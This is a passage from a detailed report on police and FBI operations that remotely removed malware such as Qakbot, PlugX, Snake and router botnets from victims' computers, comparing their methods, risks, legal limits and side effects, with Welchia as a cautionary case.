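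The number of computers the uninstaller reached is also uncertain. The FBI had identified about 700,000 infected computers worldwide, roughly 200,000 of them in the United States. It saw these infections between September 2022 and mid-June 2023, two months before the operation, so the figures don't show how many computers police cleaned. As with Emotet, the FBI had counted IP addresses. The share reached could have been higher than in the Emotet operation because Qakbot's bots made contact more often, but a computer still had to be on and connected during the 14 days the FBI requested permission for.

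### Two ways to time a removal

Both operations used the botnets' own distribution systems, but they differed in who made first contact and how long the malware stayed on the infected computers.

| | Emotet, 2021 | Qakbot, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that infected computers contacted first | Mostly hacked web servers | Other victims' computers |
| How police gained control | Seized servers and swapped the stored update | Used the botnet's keys to replace the relays' software |
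| How the removal program arrived | As a routine update | As a download ordered by the FBI server |
| When removal ran | On 25 April, up to three months later | After download, with no waiting period in the plan |
| What ran until then | An Emotet-like component that contacted police servers | The existing Qakbot malware, until the computer contacted the FBI server |
| Malware from other sources | Left in place | Left in place |

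The delay in removing Emotet gave owners more time to investigate. A Qakbot victim who received a notice some weeks later might have found Qakbot gone but a password-stealing program still running. But the Qakbot plan did not require police to keep a modified version of the malware on people's computers for months. Qakbot later returned, as Emotet had, so neither approach stopped the criminals permanently.

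The Emotet design also left more time to catch mistakes after release. Outside researchers found the Emotet file within days of the takeover and could examine the removal code long before it was due to run. The error they found was harmless, but if it had been dangerous, police would have had time to try sending a corrected version. For Qakbot, the FBI tested its two programs extensively and reviewed their source code to check that they would not affect other software. It had to catch any errors before release, because a computer would receive the uninstaller within minutes of contacting the FBI server.

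## Ordering a machine to delete the malware: Exchange, Snake and PlugX

A removal program can contain mistakes, as the police file for Emotet did. Defenders don't need one if Windows or the malware itself can already carry out a command to delete or disable the malware. The FBI relied mainly on such commands with Microsoft Exchange email servers in April 2021 and with Snake, a Russian espionage tool, in May 2023. French and US authorities did the same with PlugX between July 2024 and January 2025.

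### One delete command for each web shell

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft reported that a group it called Hafnium was breaking into Exchange servers through zero-day flaws, which attackers find before the developer can fix them. Microsoft judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The intruders left web shells on the servers so they could return. Other hackers soon used the same flaws, and public reports put the number of compromised customers worldwide at 60,000 or more.

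An FBI agent set out the bureau's plan in an affidavit, which federal prosecutors Lowery and McIntyre (2021) released in their *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents*, with many passages blacked out. The FBI had a list of the exact web addresses of web shells that appeared to be on American servers. A scan on 31 March showed which shells were still there. The agent expected most to remain, partly because their unusual file names and locations made them hard to find.

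The FBI also had the shells' passwords, although the released text doesn't explain how it got them. A plausible explanation, given in The Record's *FBI operation removed web shells from hacked Exchange servers across the US*, is that the attackers had reused the same password. If so, anyone who learned it from one captured shell could have opened the others. A later indictment alleges that these web shells were specific to Hafnium at the time, which would fit a shared design and password.

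For each shell, the agents planned to:

1. open it at its web address;
2. enter the password;
3. copy the shell as evidence;
4. send a command through the shell that deleted the shell's own file.

The affidavit includes an example of the command, with the file name removed:

`del /f "C:\inetpub\wwwroot\aspnet_client\system_web\[name].aspx"`

`del` is the Windows delete command, and `/f` makes it work on read-only files too. The rest of the command is the path to one file. The `wwwroot` folder normally holds the pages that Microsoft's web server publishes, so the FBI could work out a shell's location on the disk from its web address.

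The agents could also have used the shell to run other commands, such as ones to read email or install a patch, and only their warrant prevented them. The warrant allowed them to copy and delete the listed web shells, but not to copy anything else or otherwise change how the servers worked. Whether a search warrant can authorise deletion at all is a separate legal question.

Before the operation, the FBI ran the command on its own server. The command removed the web shell without affecting the server's other files or services. The FBI also evaluated the code and briefed an outside expert on it. The agent doesn't name the expert or report what they concluded, so the briefing is weaker evidence of safety than an independent test would have been.

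The agent asked for 14 days of access from 9 April, at any time of day or night. On 13 April prosecutors told the court the operation had ended, so it had taken five days at most. The operation could be this quick because email servers normally stay online and the FBI could contact each one directly. In the Emotet operation, police had to wait for infected computers to request an update.

The FBI's Exchange operation seems to have been the first time American agents deleted files from victims' machines without telling the owners beforehand. SecurityWeek's *FBI Agents Secretly Deleted Web Shells From Hacked Microsoft Exchange Servers* called it apparently the first known operation of its kind, which is true only in that narrow sense, since French police had already made Retadup destroy itself on victims' computers in 2019.

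### What the FBI left on the Exchange servers

The operation removed hundreds of web shells, all installed by what the Justice Department called "one early hacking group". The FBI did not patch the servers or look for other malware. It also left any shells that other groups had installed after Microsoft's announcement, when the number of attackers had grown, so a server that several groups had broken into could still have had a shell on it after the operation. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* reported that the security company Kryptos Logic had found nearly 100,000 active web shells on 23 March.

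The FBI emailed a notice from an official FBI address to owners whose contact details were public, and asked internet providers and similar companies to notify the others. The warrant application had allowed for a delay of up to 30 days before notification, in case the attackers learned of the operation and changed their shells. The operation ended so quickly that the FBI could start notifying owners much sooner.

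### How the FBI imitated Snake

Snake was far harder to command than a web shell. A unit of the FSB, Russia's security service, used it for almost 20 years to steal documents from hundreds of computers in at least 50 countries. Most of the infected machines relayed stolen documents toward Russia. The operators infected few computers and chose them carefully, which helped Snake avoid detection.

FBI agent Forry explains in *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for a Warrant* how the infected machines recognised one another. Part of Snake ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it could examine incoming internet traffic before other programs received it. Each copy of Snake had its own authentication code. If the first data packet in a new connection contained that code, Snake took over the connection. Otherwise, it passed the traffic to the program that normally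 handled it. An infected web server could therefore serve its usual visitors while receiving Russian commands through the same port.

A sender with the right code still had to set up an encrypted session. Snake's own method for this combined a random number with a secret key that both machines already held. The commands had a further layer of encryption so the relays passing them along could not read them. Snake stored its codes and keys in what Forry calls the "Queue File", together with the addresses of up to ten other infected machines.

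This design had a weakness that Sality's signed commands avoided. Snake's machines had to contact one another, so each stored the secrets a sender needed. An FBI computer with the same secrets could therefore impersonate an infected machine.

The FBI learned how Snake communicated partly by examining infected computers with their owners' permission. In 2016 it found an address in one machine's Queue File that belonged to an organisation with computers in San Jose, California. The organisation let the FBI monitor its infected machines, and their traffic led investigators to further victims in New York and South Carolina. Another owner allowed a scan for Snake but refused to have its computers monitored, and a third refused to cooperate with the investigation.

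The FBI used this work to build a program called PERSEUS, which ran on its own computers and had two uses. The simpler use was checking whether a machine was infected. PERSEUS started a connection the way Snake would, including the authentication code, and an infected machine gave a reply that only Snake produces. A clean machine treated the message as ordinary traffic and either returned a web page or closed the connection. Between 3 March and 3 May 2023, the FBI confirmed infections on eight computers in the United States, which used 19 internet addresses between them.

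PERSEUS could also complete the connection and send Snake commands. The FBI planned to use it on about 8 May to send commands, already built into Snake, that would stop the program and overwrite vital parts of it. Forry doesn't identify the commands. One of Snake's standard commands wrote data to the Queue File, so the FBI may have used it to destroy the codes and keys that Snake needed to communicate, but this is a guess. The FBI described Snake as permanently disabled, not deleted, and some of its files may have remained on the disks.

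Forry reported that the FBI had tested the method extensively and that the infected computers kept working normally afterwards. The commands were also unlikely to harm a machine the FBI contacted by mistake, because only Snake could decrypt and carry them out.

### Why the FBI did not ask the eight owners first

The FBI could in principle have asked each owner for permission, as it had with earlier victims, because there were only eight computers in five cities. Forry gave two reasons for acting remotely and all at once. The FBI had too few specialists to send to every location at the same time. If Snake had stopped working on one machine before the others, its operators could also have used the rest to study the FBI's method and improve Snake's defences, or to do more damage.

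The risk of alerting the operators is the better reason. Sending specialists to five cities would have been difficult but perhaps not impossible. An owner who refused, or who started cleaning a machine too early, could have spoiled the operation in other countries too, because foreign authorities planned to deal with Snake in their own territory at the same time. The FBI did not ask for permission to send commands to computers abroad. It promised to notify the American owners as soon as practicable and give them details of the malware it had disabled.

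The Justice Department warned those owners that the FBI had not patched any flaws or searched for other hacking tools. Snake's operators often installed a keylogger, which records everything a user types, and could use stolen passwords to return. Forry said the FBI had seen Snake survive on some computers after their owners tried to remove it.

### How $7 bought control of PlugX

Chinese hacking groups have used many versions of PlugX since at least 2008. The version that French and US authorities removed was a worm that spread through USB drives. In *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, Szappanos reported outbreaks in countries as far apart as Papua New Guinea and Ghana. The worm hid the contents of an infected drive in a folder and left a shortcut for the user to click. The shortcut opened the hidden folder, so the user saw the expected files, but it also installed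 PlugX on the computer. PlugX then infected any other drive plugged into that computer. It also copied certain files to a hidden folder on the drive, which let the attackers take documents from computers with no internet connection.

The malware contained the IP address of its command-and-control server. On 21 September 2023, two researchers at the French security company Sekoia found that nothing was responding at that address. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) describes how the researchers acquired the address for $7 and set up a simple server there, which received about 1,000 requests a second. Over six months, requests came from more than 2.5 million IP addresses in over 170 countries, but from only 90,000 to 100,000 on a given day. The daily figure is probably the better guide to the number of infected computers.

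Sekoia could also send commands. PlugX encrypted its messages with a key made of two parts, one stored in the malware, where Sekoia could read it, and one supplied by the server. PlugX did not use public-key cryptography or check a certificate to confirm that the server belonged to its operators, so the infected computers accepted commands from whoever held the server's address.

This also made it risky to leave the malware in place. Aimé and Meslay warned that anyone who took over the server, or could intercept traffic to it, could send arbitrary commands to the infected machines. The original operators had apparently abandoned the machines, but another criminal or intelligence service could have taken control just as cheaply.

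PlugX had a built-in self-delete command, numbered 0x1005. Sekoia found that a single web response was enough to trigger it and that the same response worked on every infected computer. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* Warrant lists what the malware did when it received the command:

1. It deleted the files it had created.
2. It deleted the Windows registry entries that started it when the computer was switched on.
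3. It created a temporary script.
4. It stopped running.
5. The script deleted the PlugX program and its folder, and then the script itself was removed.

The script was necessary because Windows normally won't delete a program while it is running.

### The decision about USB drives

The self-delete command cleaned the computer but not the USB drives that had infected it. Aimé and Meslay therefore developed another method, which used six web responses to create a program in the computer's temporary folder and run it. The program removed PlugX from the computer and from any infected drive plugged in at the time. It also moved the hidden files back to where the owner would expect them.

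The researchers called this method "very intrusive" because it rearranged folders on the drive and deleted the documents that PlugX had collected there. A mistake could have damaged the drive owner's files, and the drive might not have belonged to the computer's owner. Deleting the collected documents would also have destroyed evidence of what the attackers wanted. The benefit was also limited, because the program did not install itself permanently and could clean only drives that were connected when it ran.

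Given those limits, the self-delete command was the more sensible choice for most computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reported that the campaign mainly used this command, which leaves open whether some countries also cleaned drives. The Hacker News (2024) corrected its story to note that the tool could clean them. The American warrants covered only the self-delete command.

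The drawback was that a cleaned computer could catch PlugX again from a drive that was still infected. While defenders controlled the server, they could send the removal command again when the computer next made contact. This may help explain why Sekoia sent 59,475 removal messages to only 5,539 addresses, an average of almost 11 each. Several computers sharing one address, or commands that failed the first time, could also have raised the number. Sekoia could not reach infected computers that had no internet connection, and it advised antivirus companies to improve their detection of the worm.

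### How countries agreed to the removal

Sekoia could have sent the self-delete command to every infected computer from the address it had bought for $7. But it worried about the legal consequences of changing computers in so many countries, so it proposed what it called "sovereign disinfection". As Paganini (2024) explains in *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*, Sekoia offered national cybersecurity teams and police the data on infections in their own country, so they could decide whether to go ahead with the deletion.

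In April 2024 Sekoia publicly invited these authorities to contact it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 34 countries asked for data from the server and 22 expressed interest in removing the malware, but only ten carried out the removal. The Paris prosecutor's office and the French Gendarmerie supervised the work, which began on 18 July. The first hundred or so victims to benefit were in France, Malta, Portugal, Croatia, Slovakia and Austria.

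Sekoia took a week to build a website where each country could manage its own removals. Officials logged in, looked at the infections and chose the networks or ranges of addresses they wanted to clean. When a computer at one of those addresses contacted the server, the server sent the removal message and logged it.

This system let a country start with a single network and stay within its own legal limits, but it also left most infections in place. In a December 2024 update to its report, quoted by The Hacker News, Sekoia called the low number of addresses unsurprising because the participating countries were not the worst affected and some had selected only particular networks. The governments had agreed to the removal, but the computers' owners had not necessarily agreed. In the United States, internet providers were to tell the owners afterwards.

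The FBI used the same server, which a French police agency had access to. When an infected computer contacted the server, the server used one of PlugX's functions to request the computer's IP address. If the address was in the United States, the server sent the self-delete command. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or send any of the owner's data to the server.

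Each warrant lasted 14 days, and the FBI obtained nine of them between August 2024 and January 2025. It needed more than one because a home computer might be switched off for weeks. In December the agent reported that the rate of removals was still steady, which suggested that many infected computers had yet to make contact.

The Justice Department put the final total at about 4,258 American computers and networks. At least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but as with Emotet, that isn't a count of computers still infected. The American total and Sekoia's 5,539 addresses may overlap, so adding them could count some removals twice.

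### What each operation risked and what evidence it kept

The three operations gave the FBI different degrees of control over what happened on the victim's machine.

| | Exchange | Snake | PlugX in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| What defenders sent | A Windows command to delete one file | Snake's own commands, through an imitation of its protocol | PlugX's own self-delete command |
| How they chose the machines | A list of web shell addresses | A list of eight computers that had passed a test | Any American computer that contacted the server |
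| Who decided what to overwrite or delete | The FBI | The FBI, within the limits of Snake's commands | The authors of PlugX |
| What could go wrong | A wrong file path could delete a legitimate file | A failed overwrite could disrupt the computer | An untested version could behave differently, or an address could give the wrong country |
| Evidence the warrant let the FBI copy | The web shells | None specified | No content, only technical details such as IP addresses |

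The Exchange command was the simplest to check, because anyone who knows Windows can see what it deletes. However, the server would have deleted a legitimate file if an agent had entered the wrong path. The FBI could not make that mistake with PlugX, but it had to trust deletion code that the attackers had written. Snake was probably the riskiest of the three for the computer, because part of it ran in the kernel and handled all incoming connections. The FBI's tests found no harm in any of the three cases, though they could not cover every configuration.

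The PlugX operation carried an additional risk because the FBI did not know in advance which computers it would clean. An IP address shows only roughly where a computer is, as the agent acknowledged in the affidavit. If a traveller or company abroad connected through an American address, their computer could therefore have received a command that the US court had no clear power to authorise.

Only the Exchange plan included copying the malware before deleting it. The copies could help prosecutors show which group had broken into a server. In April 2026, Italy extradited Xu Zewei, a Chinese man accused of taking part in the Hafnium intrusions, according to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*. The indictment alleges that he and others installed web shells on Exchange servers, but the department has not said whether it will use the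 FBI's copies as evidence.

The FBI had less need to copy Snake from the eight computers because it had already collected samples and decrypted traffic from other victims. It also understood PlugX already, and copying files from thousands of homes would have intruded much more on privacy. But an owner whose computer had carried PlugX for four years might want to know which documents the attackers took, and the self-delete command removed the malware's files before the owner had a chance to examine them.

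## Removing malware and closing the way back in: routers and websites

The delete commands that the FBI sent to Exchange servers and PlugX computers didn't change the victims' settings. That is a serious gap on a router, which is nearly always online and which its owner seldom checks. If defenders delete the malware but leave a default password or an unpatched flaw, attackers can soon infect the router again. From 2022 the FBI therefore changed the device's settings as well as removing the malware. In CyberScoop's *Inside the FBI's router takedown that cut off APT28's 'tremendous access'*, Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, said the bureau had moved from sinkholing domains to steps that block attackers "at the door of these routers".

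Leatherman began his account with VPNFilter, malware that the Russian military intelligence group Sandworm had put on about 500,000 routers by 2018. The FBI cut the malware off from infrastructure it depended on and asked the public to reboot their routers. That broke up the botnet, but Sandworm built a replacement called Cyclops Blink, mostly on WatchGuard firewall devices. The Justice Department says Cyclops Blink appeared as early as June 2019.

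### Cyclops Blink: cleaning only the control devices

In Cyclops Blink, thousands of infected devices served as bots, and a small number of infected firewalls served as control devices that passed orders to them. *Companies were slow to remove Russian spies' malware, so FBI did it*, a 2022 Ars Technica article reposted by The Digital Insider, reports that FBI agents interviewed a company with an infected device in September 2021, and that the company let them copy the device and watch its network traffic. The agents took the malware apart, found the addresses of other control devices, and learned that these devices received their orders from a "panel" run by Sandworm through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. By January 2022 the FBI could imitate the panel, so it reached the control devices through the malware's own channel.

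A court approved the operation on 18 March. By then, public warnings had reduced the number of known bots by only about 39%, according to TechTarget's *How the FBI took down the Cyclops Blink botnet* (2022). Investigators had found control devices at 26 internet addresses, 13 of them in the United States. The FBI used commands to confirm that the malware was present, record each device's serial number and retrieve the malware's stored lists of addresses, and then to remove the malware and change the firewall rules.

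Sandworm had got in through a flaw in WatchGuard's devices that let outsiders bypass the login to the management panel if the owner had left that panel open to the internet. WatchGuard had fixed the flaw in May 2021, but the fix protected only owners who installed it. If the FBI had just deleted the malware, Sandworm could have used the same panel to put it back, so the FBI also needed firewall rules. WatchGuard helped the FBI write rules that kept Sandworm out of each device until its next reboot without affecting the device's other functions.

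Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker quoted in the Ars Technica article, said it is "always dicey" for police to modify a server they don't control. But he thought the benefits clearly outweighed the risks here, especially given the manufacturer's involvement.

In the Cyclops Blink operation, the FBI removed malware only from the control devices and, according to the Justice Department, did not communicate with the bots. The bots could no longer receive orders through the cleaned devices, but they still carried the malware, and the department warned that they might remain vulnerable to Sandworm. A headline at the time, iTnews' *FBI Cyclops Blink operation disinfected thousands of WatchGuard appliances*, greatly exaggerated the number of devices the FBI cleaned.

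### The KV Botnet and the effect of a restart

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state, routed its attacks through the KV Botnet, a network of hacked home and small-office routers. This made the attacks seem to come from ordinary American internet connections. Most of the routers were Cisco and Netgear models so old that the manufacturers had stopped issuing security updates. Restarting a router removed the malware, but owners typically didn't know their routers were infected, and a restarted router was as easy to infect as before.

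An FBI agent set out the plan for removing the malware in the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, sworn on 6 December 2023. The FBI would first use the botnet's own commands to request the addresses of infected routers and of the machines controlling them. Only an infected router could respond, so a response would also confirm the infection. The FBI would then send another command in the malware's own protocol to delete the malware.

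A Justice Department copy of a parallel affidavit lists further commands that would go out at the same time:

1. One would protect the router against reinfection. The government blacked out how.
2. Where some of the malware remained, another would make it communicate only with itself.
3. Others would block incoming traffic that only the KV malware used, and outgoing traffic to the machines that controlled the router.
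4. The last would stop the botnet's VPN process, an encrypted connection through which the hackers could reach the router directly.

The third command kept other machines in the botnet from contacting a cleaned router, reversing the FBI's commands and reconnecting it to the botnet. The agent asked for 14 days to repeat the commands, so some of those machines might stay active long after the first routers were clean. The fourth command dealt with a second access channel.

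The FBI would not install any software or remove other malware. It tested the delete command on every type of Cisco and Netgear router it had identified in the botnet and found that it did not affect legitimate files.

All the protective settings disappeared when the router restarted. The agent presented this as a benefit to owners, who could reverse what the FBI had done, and it does limit the harm if a change causes trouble. But restarting was also the simplest way for an owner to get rid of the KV malware, and a restart or a power cut would remove the protection along with it. SecurityWeek's *US Gov Disrupts SOHO Router Botnet Used by Chinese APT Volt Typhoon* reports the Justice Department's warning that a restart without similar precautions would leave the router open to reinfection.

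No manufacturer's patch was coming for these models. Danny Adamitis of Black Lotus Labs, a research group that had studied the botnet, told SecurityWeek that the only solution was to "rip and replace" them. The FBI's settings could therefore only give owners time to buy a new router, which helped only if they knew they needed one. The agent asked to delay notice for up to 60 days so that the hackers would not learn of the operation and change the malware. The FBI would then send notices to internet providers to pass on to their customers and publish an announcement online. Some routers could have restarted and lost their protection before their owners heard anything.

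The FBI later disabled another botnet linked to China with commands that, according to the Justice Department, also used the malware's native functions.

### Moobot: blocking remote management

In January 2024 the FBI acted against a botnet that Russian military intelligence had taken over from criminals. The criminals had installed malware called Moobot on Ubiquiti routers that still had their publicly known default passwords. Hackers from the intelligence service's Unit 26165, also known as APT28 or Fancy Bear, then used Moobot to add their own scripts and files to the routers. They used the routers to hide their activity, including campaigns to steal logins from governments and companies.

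According to the Justice Department, the FBI used Moobot, the same malware the Russians had used, to copy and delete the stolen data and malicious files on the routers. The department didn't explain in its announcement how the FBI got Moobot to accept its commands.

The FBI also changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote management, which stopped anyone on the internet from logging in with the default password. Owners could still log in from their own network and undo the change, or they could undo it with a factory reset, which restores a router's original settings. The department didn't list an ordinary restart as a way to undo the change, so this block was probably more durable than the KV Botnet settings.

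However, a factory reset could make things worse. The FBI recommended it because it cleared out malicious files, but it also restored the default password and removed the FBI's firewall rules. An owner who only reset the router would have had a clean device that anyone could log in to. The FBI could have prevented this for a while by setting new passwords, but it would have had to get each one to the right owner. The FBI told owners to change the passwords themselves and to keep the routers off the internet until they had done so.

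During the operation, the FBI also had the routers temporarily collect routing information, which shows where traffic comes from and goes to but not its contents, to detect any Russian attempt to interfere. This was a sensible precaution against an opponent that could try to retake the routers, but it meant that the FBI was using victims' equipment to gather information about new events as well as copying what was already there.

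Officials gave different figures for the size of the operation. The department described a network of hundreds of routers, while The Boston Globe (2024) quoted the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, as saying "well over a thousand". The head of the FBI's Boston office cited over a thousand routers in the United States and around the world, so the department's figure may cover only the American ones.

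### Operation Masquerade: an intrusion without malware

The same Russian unit later broke into thousands of TP-Link routers and changed their DNS settings, this time without leaving any malware for the FBI to command. DNS is the system that turns a website's name into the internet address of a server. A router normally gets these addresses from the internet provider's DNS servers, but the hacked routers got them from Russian ones. For selected targets, the Russian servers gave the address of an imitation site, such as a fake Outlook login page, where the hackers could collect passwords and emails.

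Leatherman told CyberScoop that a router passes its DNS settings to every device in the house, and that the change was almost invisible to users. Antivirus software on a laptop had nothing to detect because the hackers were using the router's own functions.

The Justice Department announced the American response, Operation Masquerade, on 7 April 2026. The FBI sent the routers commands that collected evidence of the hackers' activity, removed the Russian DNS servers from the settings and made the routers get legitimate ones from their internet providers. The commands also blocked the way the hackers had originally got in. The FBI tested the commands on the affected TP-Link hardware and firmware (the built-in software that runs a router). MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a government-funded research centre, helped test and validate them.

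The department has not disclosed how the FBI gained access to the routers. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reported that the FBI used the same remote access method as the Russians. That is plausible because the hackers had exploited known flaws to steal router logins, and the routers had no malware whose protocol the FBI could have imitated. But the manufacturer or internet providers could also have helped the FBI.

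Based on the evidence the department has published, the word "patched" in the headline is wrong. A patch would have replaced the faulty firmware, but the commands described in the department's summary of the court papers reset DNS settings and blocked an entry route. The department still tells owners to install the latest firmware or replace routers that no longer get updates. iTnews also likened the operation to the FBI's 2021 removal of web shells from Exchange servers, which did not patch the servers either.

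An owner who reads that the FBI has already patched the router may wrongly decide not to update it. Owners can undo the FBI's changes with the reset button or through the router's management pages, and a reset would probably reopen the hackers' original way in if the firmware were still out of date. Resetting the DNS settings also did not secure passwords that the hackers had already collected.

The four router operations followed a similar pattern, but the protection they left depended on different things.

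| Operation | Route the FBI used | What it removed | What it changed to keep attackers out | What undoes the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclops Blink, 2022 | Imitation of the operators' control panel | Malware on the control devices | Closed management ports | A restart |
| KV Botnet, announced 2024 | The botnet's own commands | Malware | Blocked the botnet's traffic and took one undisclosed step | A restart |
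| Moobot, 2024 | The Moobot malware | Malicious files and stolen data | Blocked remote management | A factory reset or a local login |
| Masquerade, 2026 | Undisclosed | Russian DNS servers in the settings | Blocked the original entry route, by undisclosed means | A factory reset or the management pages |

### SocGholish: websites that infect their visitors

Cleaning a hacked website can protect many more people than cleaning a router, because the site may be infecting everyone who visits it. But the way back in is harder to close on a website. The FBI could block remote management on a home router because the owner can still log in from inside the house. A website's owner usually logs in over the internet, through the same page as an attacker who has stolen the password, so police can't simply block that page.

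SocGholish, which police link to the Russian criminal group Evil Corp, has spread since 2017 through hacked sites that run on WordPress, a widely used program for building websites. Visitors see a fake notice that their browser needs an update. Installing the "update" gives the criminals access to the visitor's computer, and they can then install ransomware.

In June 2026, police from the Netherlands, Canada, the United States and Germany acted together against the malware group SocGholish. The Dutch police's *International law enforcement initiate hunt on malware group SocGholish* reports that the operation took down 106 servers and domains and cleaned 14,971 websites. Dutch officers removed backdoors and malware from the sites. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police's *Operation Endgame* (2026) reports that investigators in Vancouver used information from the Dutch police to develop a technique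 for interrupting the malware, then refined the technique with their partners.

Neither force has explained how the technique works or how police got into the websites. They could have used the criminals' backdoors, much as the FBI used web shells on Exchange servers. They could also have logged in with site passwords, since the Dutch police had identified leaked logins, and Dutch law gives police some powers to hack into computers. Police clearly cleaned other people's websites in the SocGholish case, but it is uncertain whether they did so through the attacker's own channel.

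The RCMP said the technique would also prevent SocGholish from reinfecting the sites, but gave no test results. Both forces told site owners to change their passwords, turn on multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), delete any unfamiliar WordPress accounts and keep their sites updated. This advice suggests that the protection is narrow. The technique might stop SocGholish from working on a site but still let an attacker with a valid password log in and install something else.

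Police told the owners of the cleaned sites what had happened, and the RCMP said that every compromised Canadian organisation had been notified. Logins for a much larger group of 1.4 million websites had leaked, which put those sites at risk even if they had not been infected. The Dutch police warned their owners through services such as HaveIBeenPwned, where people can check whether their details have leaked, and the Shadowserver Foundation.

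The RCMP also reported the "mass disinfection" of 2,488 computers and counted the 14,971 websites separately. The computers probably belonged to website visitors who had installed a fake update. But some could be web servers, which can each host many websites, so the two figures could overlap. The Dutch announcement doesn't mention the 2,488 computers.

### Why the Gootloader figures differ

Gootloader also spread through hacked WordPress sites, where its operators posted fake legal documents for people to download. The more than 100 servers that US authorities cleaned in November 2026 included some of these sites, according to the Justice Department. In the same international action, police cleaned 681 infected websites and took down 14 servers and 218 domains, according to Europol figures reported in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*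 (Otto, 2026).

The figures can all be correct, because the American one is for servers and Europol's larger one is for websites, and one server can host several websites. The American figure may also cover only the work done under US warrants, while Europol added up results from all the countries involved. The 14 servers that police took down were probably the criminals' own, since police would want to clean a victim's server and leave it running.

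None of these figures is a count of cleaned home or office computers. The Justice Department estimates Gootloader has infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, but did not say the operation had removed the malware from them. It said the Shadowserver Foundation was working with internet providers and national response teams to identify infected systems, notify victims and help clean up.

The department also did not say how the FBI reached the servers or what commands it sent, only that it had court authorisation. It did not mention any change to the sites' settings. As with SocGholish, the authorities left it to WordPress owners to change their passwords, turn on multi-factor authentication and patch their sites.

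## Side effects on victims' machines, and how long the repair lasts

Police who clean a machine they have never seen may damage it, and the attackers may come back. The public evidence is much better about the attackers' return than about damage, because researchers watch for new versions of well-known malware, but agencies have published little about what happened to the machines they cleaned.

A removal can go wrong in at least five ways:

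- The command crashes a machine whose configuration the defenders never tested.
- The machine stops or restarts while it is controlling hospital equipment or a production line.
- The removal destroys evidence, as when PlugX's self-delete command erased the malware's files before owners could examine them.
- The owner believes the machine is clean while other malware remains, as TrickBot could on computers that had Emotet.
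- The defenders leave a channel open and somebody else uses it.

Testing can reduce the risk of a crash, but not the risk of lost evidence or false reassurance, because both can happen even when the code works as planned.

### Welchia, a worm that installed a patch

The best-documented case of a well-meant repair causing damage is Welchia, also called Nachi, a worm that appeared on 18 August 2003. A week earlier, another worm, Blaster, had begun infecting Windows computers through a flaw in RPC, a Windows service that lets programs on different machines call one another. Welchia got in through the same flaw. *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (Naraine, 2003) reports that Welchia deleted Blaster's program file, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch for the flaw, and then rebooted the computer.

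Welchia also looked for more machines to infect, and this did much of the damage. Its pings, short messages that check whether a machine is switched on, crowded out normal traffic on large company networks. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* instead attributed the congestion to many computers downloading the patch at once, and both could have contributed. Companies that had already installed the patch could still be infected, because Welchia could also enter through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Vincent Weafer, a director at Symantec, told Naraine that the worm was keeping administrators from cleaning up after Blaster.

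Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported that the worm nearly halted web services on 50,000 US Navy PCs. The Navy had known about Microsoft's patch for a month but was still testing it because earlier patches had caused problems. It had planned to start installing the patch that week. "Usually, it rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you," a Navy captain said of this caution. Welchia was written to install the patch without waiting for owners to test it.

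Welchia also infected cash machines at two financial institutions. Poulsen (2003) reported, citing the manufacturer Diebold, that the infected machines began scanning for others to infect. The banks' security systems detected the unusual traffic and automatically cut the machines off, so the scanning alone was enough to put them out of service.

Weaver (2003) argued in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* that the Navy's experience should have ended the case for worms that fix other worms. He cited a report that three-quarters of the network was unusable. Route Fifty's figures suggest about half, since the network had roughly 97,000 users, but even that is a severe failure for a repair.

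But most of the harm came from Welchia's spreading, and none of the police removals spread by themselves. The FBI sent its Exchange command to a list of known web shells, and the PlugX server replied only to computers that contacted it. Welchia is therefore strong evidence against self-spreading repairs but much weaker evidence against a command sent to chosen machines.

### Which objections to "good" viruses still apply

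Vesselin Bontchev, a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, asked members of an online forum why they thought a beneficial virus was a bad idea. His 1994 paper *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* sorts their answers into twelve objections. The table applies each objection to a removal command that does not spread.

| Objection to a "good" virus | Does it apply to a targeted command? |
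|---|---|
| The author can't control where it goes | Only slightly, though an internet address can mislead defenders about a machine's location |
| Antivirus software can't tell it from a bad virus | Sometimes, if defenders install a new program |
| Its copies waste computing resources | Hardly at all |
| The author can't recall copies that contain a bug | Yes, once the command has run |
| It may interrupt or break other programs | Yes |
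| An ordinary program could do the same job | No, because a targeted command doesn't copy itself |
| It changes people's data without permission | Yes, unless the owner agrees |
| It may cost the owner technical support or breach copyright | Rarely for deleting malware, possibly for changing a product's settings |
| Attackers could misuse it | Yes, while the channel remains open |
| It gives irresponsible virus writers an excuse | Possibly, if vigilantes cite police operations as a precedent |
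| It undermines users' trust in their own machines | Yes, especially if they hear about it late |
| People distrust anything called a virus | Partly, because "the FBI hacked your router" sounds alarming too |

Most of Welchia's damage falls under loss of control and wasted resources, two problems that a targeted command largely avoids. The objections about bugs, compatibility, permission and misuse still apply.

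A faulty removal command affects only the machines that receive it, whereas a faulty virus keeps spreading after its author finds the mistake. But if the command deletes the malware, defenders can no longer use the malware's channel to send a correction.

To illustrate the compatibility problem, Bontchev imagined a hospital computer that controls life-critical equipment. A "good" virus on it asks for permission before it infects each program. Nobody is at the keyboard to answer, so an urgent program is left waiting and the patient dies. Asking for consent on the infected machine can therefore be dangerous, even though it seems easy.

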